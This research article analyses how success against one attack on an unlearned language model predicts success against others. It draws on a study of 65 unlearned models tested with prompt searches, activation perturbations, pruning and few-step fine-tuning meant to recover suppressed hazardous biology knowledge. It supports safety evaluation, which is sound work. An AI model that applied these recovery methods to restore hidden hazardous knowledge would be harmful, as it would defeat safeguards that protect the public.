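# How success against one attack on an unlearned model predicts success against others

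## What an attack on an unlearned model measures

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained language model while leaving the rest of the model intact. Interest in it first grew out of privacy law, which in some places gives people a right to have their data deleted. In AI safety, the target is hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible. A model that lacks this knowledge cannot pass it on, even to a user who gets past its training to refuse. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding goal, which is that the model should neither show nor retain the targeted knowledge and should perform as well as before on unrelated tasks.

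An unlearning run normally uses two collections of text. The forget set represents the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents everything else. The simplest methods raise the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. Another common method, RMU, acts on the model's activations, the values it computes as it processes text. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes RMU as changing the weights (the model's learned numbers) so that hazardous text produces activations close to a fixed random pattern, while harmless text produces much the same activations as before.

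Neither approach locates a stored fact and erases it, so after unlearning the knowledge may be gone or merely hard to reach. An attack tests this by trying to recover the knowledge. Evaluators can run only a few attacks on any model, so they need to know how well the result of one predicts the results of those they did not run.

### Suppression and removal

Unlearning can suppress knowledge, which leaves it in the weights but stops the model from showing it, or remove it, so that there is nothing left to recover. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a grade between the two, in which unlearning weakens the knowledge inside the model and an attacker may recover part of it. The survey counts most gradient-based methods, which adjust the weights step by step to change the model's error, as suppression.

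The cleanest standard of removal is a model statistically identical to one trained from the start without the forget set. Training a large model again is impractical, however, and nobody has a full list of the documents from which a model learned, say, virology. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore define removal fact by fact. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and the training data said so. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols, let *Y* be the correct answer, *θ* the weights before unlearning and *U* the unlearning procedure. Removal then means

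I(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits only facts that no one could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, unlearned all of them, retrained the model on four fifths and then tested it on the remaining fifth. Retraining on the other facts cannot teach the model the ones in the last fifth, so correct answers there are evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. Their main model was Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and each fifth had 157 questions. For knowledge from the model's original training, they recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, with every unlearning method that largely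 preserved performance on unrelated tasks. Comparing against the retrained original model accounts for the benefit of practice with the question format.

A successful attack of this kind is good evidence of suppression, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of removal, because a different attack might have worked. Xu and colleagues likewise argue that passing any test suite supports a claim of removal only for the conditions the evaluator tested.

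### From a test score to an attack gain

Most experiments on this question use one test, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The paper counts 1,520 questions in the biology part, WMDP-Bio. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to or borders on the most dangerous material, because a public test of that material would itself be a hazard. The model's answer is normally whichever letter from A to D it gives the highest probability.

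Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and its score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. To check whether the knowledge could still be recovered, they trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, and it did little better than chance. They also ran an automated prompt search on a larger unlearned model, using one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search failed after 2,500 steps, although it had needed fewer than 50 on the original model. They took these results as signs of robust unlearning, but conceded that the method did not stop anyone with the weights from training the knowledge back in.

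Attack gain puts a number on such a check:

attack gain = score after the attack − score before the attack.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measure attack gain in their study of 65 unlearned models. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, report an earlier example from Jakub Łucki and colleagues. Unlearning with RMU had lowered a model's WMDP-Bio score from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised it back to 62.4%. The attack gain is 32.5 points, out of the 34.5 that unlearning had removed.

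A small gain can mean that unlearning had lowered the model's score only a little, so an evaluator needs the starting score as well as the gain. Another method that Li and colleagues tried left Zephyr-7B at 45.2%, so full recovery would have raised its score by only about 20 points, compared with 36 for their own method. The model unlearned with the other method had less to regain because it still showed more hazardous knowledge.

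A gain in score can also come from information in the attack itself. Feng and colleagues examined a prompt attack that places one optimised string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) before every question. They estimate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits of information. The correct answers it produced on a test of just under 1,300 questions amount to about 1,430 bits, so the string has room for the answers, but this does not show that it contains them. The researchers then optimised a string on a copy of a small model that they had trained on the test questions, and gave the string to the ordinary version of the model, which had not been unlearned. Its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. There was no unlearning to reverse, so the 14-point gain came from information in the string or from better handling of multiple-choice questions.

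The question format also matters. With the optimised string in place, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% on WMDP-Bio when they scored the model's choice of letter, but 26.3% when they scored its written answers. Fine-tuning has a similar weakness. When they trained a model on questions about some fictitious authors, it improved on questions about other fictitious authors, even though the model was released before any of these authors were invented.

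Comparisons between attacks have the same problem. If two attacks both make a model better at multiple-choice questions, their gains may be correlated for a reason unrelated to hidden knowledge.

### Three families of attack

The attacks differ in what they change, and therefore in the access they need.

| Family | What changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attack | Only the text that goes into the model | Ability to send queries |
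| Activation attack | The model's internal values while it runs | Control over the running model |
| Fine-tuning attack | The weights, through further training | The weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model on request |

Prompt attacks range from a handwritten preamble to strings found by computer search. Some searches need access to the model's internals while they run, but the finished prompt is ordinary text that any user could type. An activation attack adds a disturbance to the model's computation without changing the question or the weights. It can do this at the embedding layer, where the model turns tokens into lists of numbers, or in a later layer.

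A fine-tuning attack usually trains the model for a few steps on a few examples. Researchers call it relearning when the goal is to restore unlearned knowledge. Benign fine-tuning, on harmless and unrelated text, can also weaken unlearning, so a customer who adapts a model for ordinary work may partly undo it by accident. "Tampering attack" is the wider term for any attack that changes activations or weights, including pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero.

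*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls query-only access black-box and full access white-box. It also describes an arrangement in which auditors can run any procedure on a model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. With that arrangement, an evaluator can run tampering attacks on a model whose eventual users will only type prompts.

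*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested a single model, trained to forget the Harry Potter books, with methods that included jailbreak prompts, questions in other languages and relearning. Tests on one model can show that one attack works where another fails, but it takes many models to show whether those vulnerable to one attack tend to be vulnerable to the others.

### Why evaluators want a proxy

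Nobody can try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens, which is more, as Che and colleagues note, than the number of particles in the known universe. Evaluators search a tiny part of that space, so

largest gain found ≤ largest gain that exists,

and the search gives no indication of how wide the gap is. The gap is a practical problem. Deeb and Roger cite a case in which RMU held up well against many automated attacks and then gave way to prompts that people had written by hand.

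A proxy is one attack run in place of several. An attack with more access might reveal weaknesses that a prompt search would miss. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued for this in a forum post on "generalized" adversarial testing, which LessWrong's *Adversarial Training* index lists under 30 July 2024. His argument borrows from safety engineering, where engineers test a structure under more stress than it will meet in use. In a talk that year, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* (Casper, 2024), he gave the example of a building designed to carry five times its maximum expected load. For language models, the extra stress would come from small changes to activations and weights. He hypothesized that robustness to such changes can predict robustness to prompts that are hard to foresee, and he presented this as still to be tested.

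The hypothesis had some earlier support. The audit paper by Casper and colleagues had argued that resistance to activation attacks gives stronger assurance than resistance to prompts, and cited several studies of image-recognition models in which the first kind of resistance indicated the second.

The engineering analogy is limited because a floor that holds five tonnes will also hold one, whereas attacks can't be ranked on a single scale. Someone with the weights can do everything a user can do and more, so the best possible attack with the weights must be at least as strong as the best possible prompt. But an evaluator runs one particular fine-tuning recipe for a limited number of steps, and that recipe may not beat a particular prompt. Only experiments can show whether it usually does.

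### Three meanings of "predicts"

Researchers use "predicts" for several different findings. Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, separates two of them: some attacks correlate with prompt attacks and can serve as a rough gauge, while fine-tuning tends to exceed prompt attacks and gives a cautious estimate. The regressions that Che and colleagues ran add another. For a prompt attack and some second attack, the claims are:

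- (a) Correlation: the two attacks rank models alike, so a model with a high gain under one tends to have a high gain under the other. Studies usually report a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no straight-line relation.
- (b) Upper bound: the second attack's gain is at least as large as the prompt attack's on every model. This is a pattern observed in a set of models, and the next model could break it.
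- (c) Better forecast: an evaluator who knows the second attack's gain can estimate the prompt attack's gain with less error than one who does not. The strictest version uses a held-out attack, meaning one that played no part in building the forecast.

Papers do not always distinguish these claims. Feng and colleagues write that fine-tuning attacks "establish an upper bound" on other attacks, but cite an earlier version of the study by Che and colleagues, who describe a tendency in their experiments. Deeb and Roger expect other fine-tuning tests to correlate highly with theirs. This is a claim of type (a) and sets no limit on the size of any gain.

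Two invented examples show that (a) and (b) need not go together. The table gives the attack gains, in percentage points, for four imaginary models. The examples compare the prompt attack first with the fine-tuning attack and then with the activation attack.

| Invented model | Prompt attack | Fine-tuning attack | Activation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 38 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 30 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 42 | 5 |
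| D | 14 | 34 | 7 |

In the first invented example, (b) holds and (a) fails. The smallest fine-tuning gain is 30 points and the largest prompt gain is 14, so the fine-tuning gain is an upper bound on the prompt gain for all four models. The correlation between the two gains is exactly 0. Model A, for example, has the second-highest fine-tuning gain and the lowest prompt gain.

In the second, (a) holds and (b) fails. The activation attack's gain is half the prompt attack's on every model, so the two attacks rank the models identically and their gains have a correlation of 1.

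Suppose an evaluator wants to approve only models with a prompt gain under 10 points, which are A and B. If the evaluator applies the same limit to the fine-tuning gain instead, all four models fail. If the evaluator applies it to the activation gain, all four pass, including D, whose prompt gain is 14 points.

Whether claim (c) holds depends on what the evaluator already knows. In these four models, the prompt gain is twice the activation gain, so a line fitted to them forecasts the prompt gain perfectly from the activation gain. The fine-tuning gain does not improve a straight-line forecast, because the best line is flat at the average prompt gain of 8 points. But if the evaluator had already run another prompt attack that gave the same forecast, the activation attack would add nothing, even though its gain has a correlation of 1 with the prompt gain.

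## Sixty-five unlearned models under eleven attacks

In a 2025 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Che and colleagues ran eleven attacks on each of 65 unlearned models, which is enough models for such a comparison. They measured the attack gain on WMDP-Bio each time, for a total of 715 gains.

All 65 models are derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of Meta's open Llama 3 8B that Meta trained to follow instructions. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to it and saved eight checkpoints (copies of the weights) at even intervals during each training run, which gave 64 models. The 65th model is a public release from the developers of one of the methods.

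Every method used the same 1,600 passages from the WMDP biology forget set, with up to 1,600 passages of Wikipedia text as the retain set. Che and colleagues tuned each method to progress gradually over the eight checkpoints and to unlearn well by the end. The early checkpoints have therefore lost less hazardous knowledge than the late ones, which matters for the statistics below.

### The unlearning score

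A model can fail a biology test because it has lost the biology or because it has lost the ability to answer questions at all. Che and colleagues wanted to give less weight to models of the second kind, and to models that had unlearned little. They defined an unlearning score for this. With *M* for the original model and *M′* for the unlearned one,

S(*M′*) = ([WMDP(*M*) − WMDP(*M′*)] − [U(*M*) − U(*M′*)]) ÷ [WMDP(*M*) − WMDP(random)].

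The first bracket is the fall in the WMDP-Bio score, and the second is the fall in general usefulness, U. The divisor is the largest meaningful fall, from the original score down to guessing. The original model scores 0, and a score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on hazardous biology but is otherwise as useful as before.

U combines scores from three public tests. MMLU and AGIEval are multiple-choice tests and count for a quarter each. MT-Bench grades longer written answers and counts for half, because it is the only one that measures fluency.

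For example, representation rerouting, the method with the best result, lowered WMDP-Bio from 0.70 to 0.26, a fall of 0.44, and U from 0.6525 to 0.6425, a fall of 0.01. Its unlearning score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96.

The table gives the best checkpoint from each method. The values of U follow from the test results that Che and colleagues report.

| Method | How it works | WMDP-Bio | U | Unlearning score |
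|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70% | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | Raises error on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set | 25% | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| RMU | Pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random pattern | 26% | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| RMU+LAT | Does the same while an adversary disturbs the activations | 32% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | Makes activations on hazardous text resemble random noise | 29% | 0.60 | 0.78 |
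| ELM | Trains the model to answer like one that never knew the subject | 24% | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | Turns activations on hazardous text at right angles to their old direction | 26% | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| TAR | Trains the model against a simulated fine-tuning attacker | 28% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Projects activations so as to hurt the forget set most and other text least | 31% | 0.65 | 0.85 |

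GradDiff and TAR score poorly because their models often produced text that wasn't fluent. The models scored 0.13 and 0.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

Che and colleagues weight each model by its unlearning score when they compare attacks, so the best rerouting model counts more than ten times as much as the best TAR model. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn about models that someone might deploy, but it means that TAR hardly affects the results, although it was the only method that mostly withstood fine-tuning. If TAR models also resist prompt attacks, an unweighted comparison would show more agreement between fine-tuning and prompt attacks than the weighted one.

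### The attacks

Five attacks change only the prompt. GCG and AutoPrompt search for an effective string of tokens using gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the model's error. BEAST builds its string without gradients, using the probability the model assigns to each token. In the version of PAIR the researchers used, a second language model generates a string, receives its score and tries to improve it. The fifth is a handwritten preamble that presents the questions as part of an expert-checked answer key.

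Six attacks tamper with the model:

- The embedding attack adds an optimised disturbance of limited size at the embedding layer, to the short instruction that precedes each question.
- The latent attack does the same at layer 5.
- Pruning sets to zero the 15% of weights with the lowest importance scores.
- LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights on biology papers.
- Full fine-tuning trains all the weights on biology papers.
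- Benign fine-tuning uses LoRA on Wikipedia text.

The biology papers come from either the forget set or the retain set. LoRA and full fine-tuning on these papers are the adversarial fine-tuning attacks, and the remaining fine-tuning attack is benign. Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning stayed within 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples.

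Tampering mostly took less compute than searching for prompts. GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes (single runs of the model on an input). The embedding and latent attacks needed 600 forward and 600 backward passes (which compute gradients). Pruning needed 224 forward passes, and the handwritten prompt needed none.

All the attacks except fine-tuning used 64 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio. Each attack had to be universal, so one string or disturbance had to work for every question. This limits the problem that Feng and colleagues found with optimised strings, which may be long enough to hold the answers to the whole test. A string developed on 64 questions cannot contain answers to questions outside that set, but it may still make the model better at multiple-choice questions in general.

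The researchers also tried translating the questions and filling the prompt with many examples, but they left out both attacks because they consistently failed in these experiments. The five remaining prompt attacks were therefore selected for having shown some success. An attack that fails on every model has gains that barely vary, so its correlations with other attacks would not have been meaningful.

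Che and colleagues call their prompt attacks "held out" because no unlearning method trained against them. That does not make them held out in the stricter sense, which also requires that the attack played no part in building the prediction.

### The component analysis

Che and colleagues used principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many related measurements with a few new ones, to examine how many kinds of vulnerability the eleven attacks measured across the 65 models. If the attacks all measured a single kind, a model's gain under one would determine its gain under the other ten. Che and colleagues present this work as extending a finding by Wei and colleagues (2024), who linked the brittleness of safety training to a model's vulnerability to pruning and to low-rank changes in its weights.

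The analysis goes as follows.

1. Put the gains in a table *A* with one row per model and one column per attack, so that *A*ᵢⱼ is the gain of model *i* under attack *j*.
2. Centre the data by subtracting from each column its average. A positive entry now means that the attack worked better on this model than on the average one.
3. Multiply each row by √Sᵢ, the square root of that model's unlearning score. The next step works with squares and products of the entries, so the square root makes a model's influence proportional to the score itself.
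4. Find the weighted combination of the eleven attacks along which the models differ most. This is the first component. The second is the combination at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on up to eleven.

Each component has an eigenvalue, λ, which measures how much variation lies along it. The share of the first three is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₁₁),

and Che and colleagues found a share of 89%. Had the eleven attacks been unrelated and equally variable, three components would have covered about 27%, or somewhat more by chance in a sample of this size. The first component separates the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine.

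The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit models through related mechanisms. They write in the abstract that resistance to attack lies in a "low-dimensional robustness subspace". Casper, a co-author, was more cautious in a talk, taking the result as some evidence that the attacks are not doing "completely orthogonal or different things".

### High-variance attacks can produce the same share

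The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks. Che and colleagues describe centring the columns but not rescaling them to give every attack the same spread. Without rescaling, attacks whose gains vary widely contribute most of the variation, so the components mostly describe those attacks.

Suppose that eleven attacks are entirely unrelated. Two of them have gains with a standard deviation of 0.15 (15 percentage points), and the other nine have a standard deviation of 0.03. The variances are the squares of these figures:

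- each high-variance attack contributes 0.0225, so the pair contributes 0.0450;
- each of the others contributes 0.0009, so the nine contribute 0.0081;
- the total is 0.0531.

Three components cover both high-variance attacks and one of the others, for a combined variance of 0.0459, or 86% of the total. This is close to the reported 89%, even though no attack in the example predicts any other. The example's two strongest components would lie in the two high-variance attacks, and the real first component also separates a pair of attacks from the rest.

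In the example, eight of the nine low-variance attacks fall entirely within the 14% of variance that the three components leave out. If gains from prompt attacks also vary little, the components could explain a high share of the overall variance and still describe prompt attacks badly.

Among the best checkpoints of the eight methods, adversarial fine-tuning gains vary about as much as prompt gains if we exclude the TAR model, which has almost no weight. The gain then ranges from 31 to 47 points under the strongest tampering attack and from 1 to 14 under the strongest prompt attack. Including TAR widens the tampering range to 8 to 47 and leaves the prompt range unchanged. The earlier checkpoints probably widen the fine-tuning range more than the prompt range, because fine-tuning recovers a larger part of whatever is missing. The objection is therefore plausible, and rescaling the columns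 would settle it.

The order of the steps may cause a further distortion. A weighted analysis normally subtracts a weighted average. If Che and colleagues subtracted the plain average and then applied the weights, as their description suggests, the weighted data would no longer be centred on zero. Part of the first component would then reflect the difference between well-unlearned models and the average model. That difference should be largest under adversarial fine-tuning, since well-unlearned models have more to regain, so the same two attacks would stand apart even if nothing else distinguished them.

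### The correlation matrix

Correlation coefficients are not affected by differences in scale between attacks, because they divide each attack's variation by its spread. Che and colleagues computed a coefficient for every pair of attacks across the 65 models. The eleven attacks form 55 pairs: 10 of two prompt attacks, 30 of a prompt attack and a tampering attack, and 15 of two tampering attacks.

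Results on the five prompt attacks are strongly correlated, with pairwise coefficients from 0.78 to 0.97. GCG and AutoPrompt, the two most effective, correlate at 0.88. The square of a coefficient is the share of variation that a straight line can account for, which is about 61% for the least correlated pair and about 94% for the most correlated.

Some agreement is unsurprising, since GCG and AutoPrompt are similar algorithms. The handwritten preamble falls in the same range, which is more interesting. Trying one preamble on every model gives a ranking similar to that from a search with thousands of forward passes, though the gains may differ a good deal.

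The text accompanying the matrix gives no range for the coefficients of the 45 pairs that involve a tampering attack. It describes them as "more varied and generally weaker", both among tampering attacks and between tampering attacks and prompts. That description also covers the pairs of adversarial fine-tuning with the embedding and latent attacks, and it gives no reason to expect that either kind of attack can substitute for the other.

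The correlations among the five prompt attacks set a minimum for the share of variance that the best three components explain when every attack is rescaled to a variance of 1. The total variance is then 11. An equal mix of the five prompt attacks, which correlate at 0.78 or more, has a variance of at least 1 + 4 × 0.78 = 4.12. Adding any two tampering attacks as the other components brings this to 6.12, so the best three components must cover at least 56% of the total, ignoring the weighting by unlearning score. This is well above the 27% for unrelated attacks, but the variance shared among the prompt attacks is enough to guarantee it. Whether the tampering attacks also share variance depends on their own coefficients.

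### Tampering attacks that track prompts

An evaluator looking for a proxy cares most about the 30 mixed pairs. Che and colleagues also examined them by comparing each model's highest gain among the five prompt attacks with its gain under one tampering attack, weighting each model by its unlearning score.

The embedding attack, the latent attack, pruning and benign fine-tuning all correlated positively with the best prompt attack. This is claim (a) from the previous section, that two attacks rank models alike. In his talk, Casper singled out pruning as a possible way to gauge vulnerability to a prompt attack that the evaluator does not yet know about. Pruning is an odd candidate at first sight, since it only deletes weights that seem unimportant and doesn't target any particular weakness.

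Adversarial fine-tuning is not on the list. It behaves more like the first invented example in the previous section, where the fine-tuning gain set a ceiling but didn't rank the models. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. A caption in the paper includes "fine-tuning" among the attacks that correlate with prompts, but in the text, this clearly refers to benign fine-tuning.

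The researchers also grouped the attacks by agglomerative clustering. The procedure starts with each attack on its own and joins the two whose gains correlate most strongly. It then keeps joining the most similar groups until all the attacks are in one tree. The lower in the tree two attacks join, the more similar they are.

Attacks with similar algorithms mostly grouped together. But pruning and benign fine-tuning behaved like the gradient-free prompt attacks (BEAST, PAIR and the handwritten preamble), and LoRA and full fine-tuning resembled each other less than the prompt attacks resembled the latent attack.

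So the access an attack needs is a poor predictor of how it ranks models. Benign fine-tuning and the LoRA attack both train a small set of added weights. One of the listed LoRA settings has the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps as the benign setting, and differs only in using biology papers instead of Wikipedia text. Yet benign fine-tuning ranks models more like the handwritten prompt than like the LoRA attack. This is probably because training on biology does something that training on unrelated text cannot, such as teaching the model to use its biological knowledge again, or teaching it some biology.

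Shared material might explain part of the pattern, but it cannot explain all of it. The embedding and latent attacks used the same 64 multiple-choice questions as the optimised prompts, and all of them may have improved the model's handling of that format. Adversarial fine-tuning used papers, which contain no such questions. Benign fine-tuning did not use the questions either, yet its success still tracks that of the prompt attacks.

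### Sixty-four checkpoints from eight training runs

Che and colleagues report p values near zero for the correlations between prompts and the four tampering attacks. A p value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two attacks were unrelated. The calculation assumes that the models are independent of one another, which they are not. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote, saying that they use the value only "for geometric intuition" and not for a formal test.

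The dependence between checkpoints is strong by design. Two neighbouring checkpoints of ELM come from the same run, with the same data and settings, and differ only in how long they were trained. A prompt that works on the sixth checkpoint will probably work on the seventh, so counting both results as independent overstates the amount of evidence.

The size of the problem depends on how alike the checkpoints are. If all 65 models were independent, a correlation of about 0.24 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If each run counted as only one observation, there would be eight observations, and the correlation would have to be about 0.71. The right threshold lies somewhere between these two values, though even eight observations may be too many to assume, since RMU+LAT is a variant of RMU, and GradDiff and TAR have little weight.

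The correlations among prompt attacks all exceed 0.71, which is high enough to support the finding that these attacks agree even if the 65 models count as only eight independent ones. The correlations involving tampering attacks are weaker, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the exact coefficient. A value of 0.5 would be strong evidence across 65 independent models but weak evidence across eight.

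All the runs also start from the same model, so the study compares unlearning methods but cannot show whether two attacks would give similar results on models with different original training. The researchers list this as a limitation and note that other models may behave differently.

### A barely unlearned model has little to recover

A model that has lost little can regain only a little, so gains under every attack will tend to be small for early checkpoints and larger for late ones. This makes the attacks' results appear to agree.

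Some invented numbers give an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that unlearning has cost eight models 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40 points. Two attacks each recover a fraction of the loss, on average one half, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The fractions are independent, so a model that gives way to one attack is no more likely than any other to give way to the second. The gains nevertheless have an expected correlation of about 0.70:

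correlation = μ²Var(*d*) ÷ [μ²Var(*d*) + σ²E(*d*²)],

where *d* is the loss in points, μ is the average fraction recovered and σ is its standard deviation. Var(*d*) is the variance of the loss, and E(*d*²) is the average of its square.

Weighting by unlearning score removes some of the apparent agreement, because barely unlearned models count for less, but much of it remains. In the example, weights proportional to the loss reduce the correlation to about 0.55.

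Adversarial fine-tuning is especially prone to this effect. For every method except TAR, the strongest tampering attack raised the best checkpoint's score from 24–32% to 57–71%. When an attack returns almost every model to about the same score, the gain mostly reflects how far unlearning had lowered the model's score. Two models with equal scores before the attack would then have nearly equal gains, even if prompting attacks worked on only one of them.

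However, the shared loss cannot explain the whole matrix. It should also raise the correlation between prompt attacks and adversarial fine-tuning, but Che and colleagues found no clear relationship between those two. Something else about prompt attacks and the milder forms of tampering must make their results agree more than the shared loss alone would.

A smaller effect in the same direction comes from subtracting the same starting score from all eleven of a model's attack results. On about 1,300 questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points. If a model's starting score is 1 point too low by chance, all its gains come out 1 point too high. This hardly affects a gain of 40 points, but it matters more for prompt attacks. Their best result on five of the eight best checkpoints was a gain of only 1 or 2 points, so ranking those five models by prompt gain would partly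 reflect noise.

One remedy for the shared loss is to divide the gain by what was missing:

share recovered = gain ÷ (original score − score before the attack).

The strongest tampering attack recovered 40 of the 44 points lost (91%) for the best rerouting model and 31 of 44 (70%) for the best RMU model. The percentage recovered is erratic when the loss is small, since a random change of 2 points is 40% of a 5-point loss, so it is best to leave out the earliest checkpoints or give them little weight.

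### Correlation within one method

The correlations across 65 models mix comparisons between models from different methods with comparisons between checkpoints from the same run. The two kinds of comparison can give different results, as in this invented case with three checkpoints from each of two methods.

| Invented model | Prompt gain | Fine-tuning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Method X, early | 2 | 30 |
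| Method X, middle | 4 | 20 |
| Method X, late | 6 | 10 |
| Method Y, early | 12 | 50 |
| Method Y, middle | 14 | 40 |
| Method Y, late | 16 | 30 |

Within each method the correlation is −1, because the model becomes more vulnerable to prompts and less vulnerable to fine-tuning as training goes on. Across all six models the correlation is 0.54, but it is positive entirely because of the difference between the methods. A developer who used the fine-tuning gain to choose the best checkpoint of method X would pick the one most vulnerable to prompts.

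Anyone can run this check on the real models, because Che, Casper and colleagues released the checkpoints from *Model Tampering Evals* on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LLM-GAT's *ELM* lists that method's checkpoints in order. The simplest calculation is to subtract the average for its method and attack from each gain, then correlate the remainders between attacks. A high correlation would mean that the gains from two attacks rise and fall together as unlearning proceeds, while one near zero would mean that the published correlations come mainly from differences between methods.

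Even a high correlation would need careful interpretation, because the WMDP-Bio score tends to fall from one checkpoint to the next within a run. The amount to recover therefore grows for all attacks at once, and any two measures that rise over time will correlate. Using the share of the lost score that each attack recovers reduces this problem. Comparing changes between successive checkpoints is a stricter test of whether vulnerability to one attack jumps when vulnerability to another does.

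An evaluator choosing between finished models made by different methods needs the other comparison, with one model per method. That leaves eight data points, or six without GradDiff and TAR. Che and colleagues took a step toward this in their regressions by leaving out all the models of one method at a time and predicting them from the rest. Improving this comparison would require more unlearning methods and more original models to apply them to, since more checkpoints from the same runs would add little.

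## Few-step fine-tuning compared with the best prompt attack

Adversarial fine-tuning ranks the 65 models differently from prompt attacks, but it recovered at least as much of the missing knowledge in 64 of them. For each model, Che and colleagues compared the larger of the gains from LoRA and full fine-tuning with the largest gain from the five prompt attacks. This is claim (b) from the first section, an upper bound observed in one set of models.

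Casper recommends fine-tuning as a cautious estimate even for a closed model, whose users can only type prompts. The estimate's usefulness depends on how far it exceeds the prompt result and whether it separates the safer models from the less safe ones.

### Scores before and after the strongest attacks

The table covers the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score from each method. The table's scores are the percentage of WMDP-Bio questions answered correctly, and the gains are in percentage points. The tampering column reports the best result from six tampering attacks, of which fine-tuning was generally the most effective.

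| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Prompt gain | Tampering gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 2 | 42 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 8 | 31 |
| RMU+LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7 | 32 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 1 | 36 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 14 | 47 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 2 | 40 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1 | 8 |
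| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 1 | 33 |
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 5 | 1 |

Tampering worked better than prompting on all eight unlearned models, usually by a wide margin. But on the original model, the best prompt attack added 5 points, compared with 1 for the best tampering attack.

The original model is not one of the 65, so this does not contradict the main result, but it suggests where the bound is weakest. A model that has lost no knowledge can only gain in other ways, such as by handling multiple-choice questions better. A few steps of training on biology papers are unlikely to improve that. Exceptions to the bound are therefore most likely among checkpoints early in an unlearning run, when the model has lost little.

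The 65 models also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because most are successive checkpoints from the same eight runs. If they were independent, one exception in 65 would be compatible with a true exception rate of up to about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence. With only the best checkpoint from each method, there are no exceptions in eight cases, and the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31.

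The table is therefore compatible with an exception rate of 31% among new unlearning methods. The wide margins make a rate that high less plausible than the count alone suggests, but a method designed to resist fine-tuning could have a much narrower margin, as TAR does.

### Recovery in a single step

In one attack, Che and colleagues updated all the model's weights once to make it better at predicting 64 passages of up to 512 tokens each. This update raised the score by more than 25 points on six of the eight methods.

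The 64 passages came from the biology retain set, which consists of papers without hazardous content. WMDP-Bio has about 1,300 questions, so a gain of 25 points means more than 300 additional correct answers. The passages are unlikely to contain that many answers, and one small update is unlikely to teach them. Most of the knowledge must already have been in the weights, and this is some of the clearest evidence in the study that unlearning had suppressed it.

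Most of these models could still answer general multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, six of the eight best checkpoints scored between 59% and 63%, compared with 64% for the original model. The training step restored performance mainly on the subject that unlearning had targeted.

The largest gain from a prompt attack in the table is 14 points, so on at least six of the eight checkpoints, a single step of fine-tuning recovered more than any of the five prompt attacks, including those that needed thousands of forward passes.

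### The stated limit and the listed settings

Four of the nine fine-tuning settings that Che and colleagues list in their appendix exceed their stated limit of 16 steps and 128 examples.

| Attack | Training text | Examples | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 1 | Biology forget set | 400 | 16 | 25 |
| Full 2 | Biology forget set | 64 | 8 | 16 |
| Full 3 | Biology retain set | 64 | 64 | 2 |
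| Full 4 | Biology retain set | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| LoRA 1 | Biology forget set | 400 | 8 | 50 |
| LoRA 2 | Biology retain set | 400 | 8 | 50 |
| LoRA 3 | Biology forget set | 64 | 8 | 16 |
| LoRA 4 | Biology retain set | 64 | 8 | 16 |
| Benign | Wikipedia | 400 | 8 | 50 |

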